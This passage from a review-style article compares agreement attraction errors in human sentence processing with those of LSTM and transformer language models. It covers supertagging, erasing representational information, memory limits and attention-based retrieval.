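In another experiment, 16 people judged whether sentences with prepositional phrases were acceptable. A plural attractor raised acceptance of ungrammatical sentences from 25% to 55%. Acceptance of grammatical sentences went from 93% to 91%, although on a pure encoding account it should have fallen by roughly the same 30 percentage points.

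This asymmetry is strong evidence against a pure encoding account, though not everyone accepts that conclusion. Some earlier studies reported slower reading of grammatical sentences with attractors. Wagers and colleagues attribute at least part of that slowdown to plural nouns, which take longer to read whatever verb follows. Hammerly and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the asymmetry arises because readers are biased toward treating sentences as grammatical.

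### Why the asymmetry in LSTMs is a puzzle

Arehalli and Linzen simulated a third experiment from the same paper, which used both singular and plural subjects. The 2024 networks showed attraction from outside the clause, and it was more than four times as strong in ungrammatical sentences as in grammatical ones. The effect in grammatical sentences was still statistically significant (p < .005), so the networks showed a weaker grammaticality asymmetry than people.

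Even this was surprising, given earlier results from an LSTM of the same design. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) switched off the network's 1,300 units one at a time. Two units were critical when another noun came between subject and verb, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Without the singular unit, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87% to 54%, close to guessing.

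These units store the subject's number when the subject appears and keep it until the verb. This mechanism resembles an encoding account, which predicts equal attraction in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In 2020, Arehalli and Linzen left the conflict for future work to resolve.

In 2024 Arehalli and Linzen answered this question by dividing the network into two parts. The encoder turns the words so far into an internal state, and the decoder turns that state into a probability for each possible next word. Only the decoder's errors can depend on the verb's number, because the encoder finishes before the verb arrives, while the decoder gives "praise" and "praises" separate probabilities. They concluded that some of the errors must arise in the decoder, which corresponds roughly to retrieval.

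The asymmetry alone does not establish this, because surprisal can produce one without any retrieval error. Wagers and colleagues' prediction of equal effects concerns reading times averaged over many trials, in some of which the reader has stored the wrong number. A network has a single state for each sentence, and surprisal is the logarithm of the probability that results. Suppose that changing "musician" to "musicians" lowers the probability of the correct "praises" from 0.09 to 0.07 and raises that of "praise" from 0.01 to 0.03. Both probabilities change by 0.02, but the changes in surprisal are very different:

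- "praises" (correct): log₂(0.09 / 0.07) ≈ 0.36 bits harder
- "praise" (incorrect): log₂(0.03 / 0.01) ≈ 1.58 bits easier

A faulty encoding could therefore produce the networks' asymmetry by itself, as long as the correct verb starts out more probable.

Lakretz and colleagues provide more direct evidence that some errors arise after storage. When the network chose the wrong verb, its two long-range units had almost always kept the right number. They also found ten short-range units, which follow the number of the most recent noun, and suggest that these may interfere with the long-range units. Such interference would also help explain why the last noun had the larger effect in Franck and colleagues' sentences.

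This account does not explain the sentences about the musicians. In "the musicians who the reviewer praise", the most recent noun, "reviewer", is the true subject, so the short-range units should favour the correct verb. The interference may instead come from the long-range units, if they still hold the plural of "musicians" for the main verb later in the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues did not include agreement across relative clauses in their accuracy tests, so their results cannot confirm this.

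## Grammar training, transformers and memory limits

The LSTMs in the 2024 rerun made far more errors than people did, and often in different sentences. Researchers have since tried to make the errors more like people's by training the networks on grammar, replacing LSTMs with transformers, and limiting how much a network can recall at each word.

### Teaching an LSTM grammatical tags

Arehalli and Linzen suspected that their LSTMs followed word order because word prediction gave them too little reason to use sentence structure. In 2024 they trained five more networks on word prediction and supertagging together. Supertagging means labelling each word with a detailed tag that says how it combines with its neighbours. In "the key to the cabinets is rusty", the tag for "is" is

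(S\NP)/ADJ

The "/ADJ" means that "is" combines with an adjective on its right. The "\NP" means that the result then combines with a noun phrase on its left to form a sentence, S. To choose this tag, a network has to recognize the noun phrase before the verb and expect an adjective after it.

Both tasks used the same internal state and counted equally in training. The networks chose the right tag about 84% of the time, compared with 71% for always choosing each word's most common tag.

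The tags made no significant difference in the two experiments they were meant to help with. Attraction was still about equally strong in prepositional phrases and relative clauses. In "the threat to the presidents of the company", the last noun still had well over twice the middle noun's effect (coefficients of 0.75 and 0.28).

Three other results moved closer to the human ones. The number asymmetry grew from 0.20 to 0.34, and the effect of word order in "the boy or the girls" grew from 0.43 to 0.58. In the waitress sentences, attractors interfered less with the correct verb (0.57, down from 0.69). Arehalli and Linzen argue that random variation would have moved results away from the human ones as often as toward them. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would move toward the human results by chance one time in eight, so this is weak evidence.

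They also offer another explanation, which is that training the network on a second task may have left it with cruder shortcuts for predicting words. The networks trained on tags did predict words less well, with a perplexity of about 75 on Wikipedia compared with 67 for the others.

### Erasing the tag information

The tags might not have helped because the networks stored them separately from the information used to predict words. To test this, Arehalli and Linzen switched off the 650 units in one network's final layer one at a time. Units that mattered more for tagging tended to matter more for word prediction, but the correlation was weak (r = .21).

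They then erased everything the tagger used. The tagger is a simple classifier, C, that scores each possible tag by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's state, x. Arehalli and Linzen built a transformation, T, that removes every part of the state on which those sums depend. For any state,

C(T(x)) = 0

Every word then gets the same scores, so the tagger can only guess. They repeated the procedure on a network trained only to predict words, after first training a tagger on its finished states without changing the network. The table shows the results, where loss measures error in predicting words.

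| Network trained on | Tag accuracy before | Tag accuracy after | Word loss before | Word loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tags | 84.5% | 21.2% | 4.92 | 7.18 |
| Words only | 84.3% | 21.2% | 4.33 | 7.18 |

A tagger could recover the tags from a network never trained on them (84.3%) about as well as from one that was. The LSTM had already learned this information from word prediction, so the extra training could add little.

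The rise in word loss is harder to interpret because, as Arehalli and Linzen acknowledge, erasing the tags also removes non-grammatical information that helps with both tasks, such as which word came last.

A network can therefore encode a lot of syntactic information and still not make errors like people's. However, supertags mostly describe a word's immediate surroundings. "Of" gets the same tag whether "of the company" modifies "the presidents" or "the threat", so a network could tag every word correctly without representing which noun is closer to the verb in the tree. Arehalli and Linzen suggest trying networks that build the tree explicitly as they predict each word.

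### GPT-2 on the six experiments

Arehalli and Linzen also ran all six simulations on the small version of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. This version has 124 million parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text. On Bock and Cutting's demo tape sentences, its error rates ranged from 1.2% to 7.7%, far below those of the LSTMs, so high error rates are not a general property of neural networks.

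Better accuracy did not make the pattern of errors consistently more human, as the table shows.

| Finding in people | LSTMs trained with tags | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases cause more attraction than clauses | no difference | no difference |
| Plural attractors cause more errors | yes | yes |
| "Presidents" attracts more than "company" | reversed | yes |
| More plural verbs when the plural noun after "or" is last | yes, but much smaller | yes, but much smaller |
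| More plural verbs after "the gang on" than "the gang near" | no difference | no difference |
| More attraction with "sat near the girls" than "sat the girls" | no difference | yes |
| Attraction only with the wrong verb ("musicians") | attraction with both, more with the wrong verb | no significant attraction |

GPT-2's clearest gain over the LSTMs was in syntactic distance. The middle noun in "the threat to the presidents of the company" had about four times the effect of the last noun (0.41 versus 0.10). GPT-2's error rates, 1.9% to 9.2%, were also close to the human rates of roughly 1.3% to 9.6%. GPT-2 differs from the LSTMs in design, size and amount of training text, so the comparison cannot show which of these produced the gain.

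The loss of the grammaticality asymmetry is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. The main analysis combined singular and plural subjects, but when Arehalli and Linzen looked only at singular subjects, where attraction should be strongest, they found a significant effect (p < .05). They also tested only one GPT-2, compared with five LSTMs of each kind, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

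### Eleven transformers on two constructions

Von der Malsburg and Padó argue that results from one model or one construction may not hold for transformers in general. They tested eleven transformers from four families, ranging from about 120 million to 4 billion parameters. They took sentences from two reading experiments by Wagers and colleagues and measured the models' surprisal at the verb.

The first set had attractors in prepositional phrases, as in "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". Changing "poster" to "posters" lowered the surprisal of the incorrect "were" by about 2.4 bits on average, making it about five times as probable. All eleven models showed this effect. Across the models, attractors had no reliable effect on the surprisal of the correct verb, so the grammaticality asymmetry here was much the same as in people.

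In nine models, a singular attractor also lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb after a plural subject ("the slogans on the poster was"), an effect Wagers and colleagues did not find in readers. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that few experiments have tested this case and that two studies of speech production did find such an effect.

The second set had object relative clauses, in which the first noun is the object of the clause's verb, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote". Eight of the eleven models showed attraction when the subject was singular and the verb was wrong. The three XGLM models did not, and no model reproduced the full human pattern.

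The models departed most consistently from the expected attraction effect when the subject was plural. In ten models, the correct "want" had lower surprisal after "The marine who the officers" than after "The marines who the officers". Attraction should have the opposite effect, because the singular "marine" conflicts with "want". Averaged over the models, the incorrect "wants" also became more predictable after "marine", by a similar amount. The models may therefore have a general preference for a singular first noun that has little to do with agreement. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because the models showed no such overall preference when the subject was singular and the verb correct.

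Von der Malsburg and Padó write that, to their knowledge, this construction had not been tested in transformers. But Arehalli and Linzen had run GPT-2 on the same experiment, and so had Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*. The results are more consistent than their summaries suggest. The 2026 study tested singular and plural subjects separately. In the half of the sentences with singular subjects, both versions of GPT-2 showed attraction with the wrong verb and none with the correct one, as people do. This is the asymmetry that GPT-2 seemed to lack in 2024.

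Larger models did not behave more like people. On relative clauses, the two Gemma-3 models, which include the largest in the study, differed most from human readers. Von der Malsburg and Padó tested no models above 4 billion parameters because earlier work had found that mid-sized models match reading times best, so their results don't show how models well above that size would behave. Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023), in *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, found that larger models of another transformer family, T5, handled agreement better. But GPT-2's results had already shown that a model can make fewer errors without its errors becoming more like people's.

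Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, used transformers in four languages to test whether attractors interfere more when their form could also mark a subject. Human experiments have found this effect in English, German and Russian but not in Turkish. The models matched people in English, reproduced part of the Russian pattern, and showed no clear effect in German or Turkish.

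### Whether the models copy errors from text

People make agreement errors in writing, and some end up in training text. Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that transformers may show attraction only because they have learned to imitate such errors. This could also explain why models of the same family, which tend to share training text, behaved alike.

The 2018 classifiers showed attraction even though Linzen and Leonard had removed sentences with mismatched verbs from the training data, which is evidence against copying as a general explanation. Transformers could still be copying errors, since they have a different design and learn from web text that is often less carefully edited than Wikipedia. Training the same transformer on text with and without agreement errors would be a more direct test. Von der Malsburg and Padó leave the analysis of training data to future work.

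### The case for a weaker memory

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute part of the mismatch to memory. Until about 2022, language models that predicted words better also predicted reading times better, but with more powerful models the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen argue that these models retain too much of their training text and keep too exact a record of the sentence they are processing. A transformer's representations of earlier words stay intact instead of fading as a person's memory of them does.

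If attraction comes from confusing nouns in memory, a transformer should make fewer attraction errors than people. Oh and Linzen write that transformers show "a much lower rate of agreement attraction errors than people do", but the study they cite, Arehalli and Linzen (2024), supports a weaker claim. GPT-2's error rates were lower than people's or roughly comparable on Bock and Cutting's sentences, and about the same as people's on the sentences about presidents and companies. GPT-2 is also a single small model, so these results provide little evidence about the newer transformers that Oh and Linzen have in mind.

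Their other evidence is stronger. Readers struggle to find the subject of "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", but language models do not predict the resulting slowdown. Several studies also found that surprisal matched reading times better when researchers gave a transformer only the last few words or made it attend more to recent ones. However, Thamma and Heilbron found in 2025 that a fading memory helped transformers learn language but made their predictions of reading times worse.

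Oh and Linzen also recommend returning to recurrent networks, because their single running state limits what they can remember. The LSTMs in the 2020 and 2024 studies had this limit, but they made errors too often, and their errors were often unlike people's. They had also learned from much less text than GPT-2, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, but it suggests that a memory limit has to be of the right kind to produce humanlike errors.

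### A network that retrieves once per word

Retrieval accounts, which trace attraction to a faulty memory search at the verb, suggest one such limit. Ryu and Lewis noticed that attention in a transformer resembles this search. An attention head, one of the units that look back at earlier words, computes a query q from the current word and compares it with a key k for each earlier word. The weight on word j is

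weight(j) = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ)

The dot product q · kⱼ increases as the query and key match more closely, and the weights add up to 1. The query acts as the verb's search cues. An attractor that matches some of these cues can take weight away from the subject.

Ryu and Lewis found that GPT-2's surprisal predicted faster reading of ungrammatical sentences when an attractor matched the verb. They also found that some attention heads specialized in linking verbs to subjects, and that the weights of these heads were consistent with this kind of interference. Unlike earlier retrieval models, GPT-2 did not need features such as "plural" or "subject" to be supplied by hand.

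Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, object that the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and so performs 144 retrievals at every word, whereas people perform only one or two according to retrieval theories. They therefore built a recurrent network with a single attention head. They used the simplest recurrent design rather than an LSTM so that the network could not easily carry information over long distances in its state and would have to rely on retrieval. They trained 15 of these networks on about 103 million words of Wikipedia, ten of them with supertagging as a second task.

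They tested the networks on sentences from an experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg (2022), in which people judged whether a verb could continue a preamble. Some attractors matched the verb in number, as in "the drawer with the handles really open". Others matched it in meaning, as in "the drawer with the knife really cuts", where a knife can cut but a drawer cannot. Both kinds of attractor made people more likely to accept a verb that didn't fit the subject. The two effects were about equally large and added up when one noun matched in both ways.

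To compare the networks with these judgments, Timkey and Linzen calculated the subject's share of the attention that the verb gave to the two nouns:

relative attention = weight(subject) / (weight(subject) + weight(other noun))

If the attention weights from the verb are 0.3 for "drawer" and 0.2 for "knife", the relative attention to "drawer" is 0.6 (0.3 out of a total of 0.5). A lower value means the wrong noun is more likely to be retrieved and the problem is more likely to go unnoticed. Both kinds of attractor lowered relative attention, and their effects added up, as they do in people. But number affected relative attention more than meaning did, whereas the two had equal effects on surprisal from the same networks, as in the human data.

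The single head's results were also much less clear-cut than people's. Without an attractor, people correctly rejected the verb 75% to 90% of the time, while relative attention was only 0.53 to 0.56. The head retrieves a weighted blend of everything earlier in the sentence, so limiting the network to one retrieval does not restrict it to one noun. Supertagging made the head attend to the subject more often in ordinary text but did not change the pattern of attraction, much as in the 2024 LSTMs.

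GPT-2's surprisal also matched the human pattern on these sentences, so the experiment does not show that a limited memory is necessary. The single head does make the explanation clearer. In GPT-2, one specialized head showed attraction from number but not meaning and another showed the opposite, with no obvious way to combine them into one measure of interference. The test was also easy, because every attractor was in a prepositional phrase and every verb was wrong for its subject. It left out the relative clauses and correct verbs on which the larger transformers differed from people.
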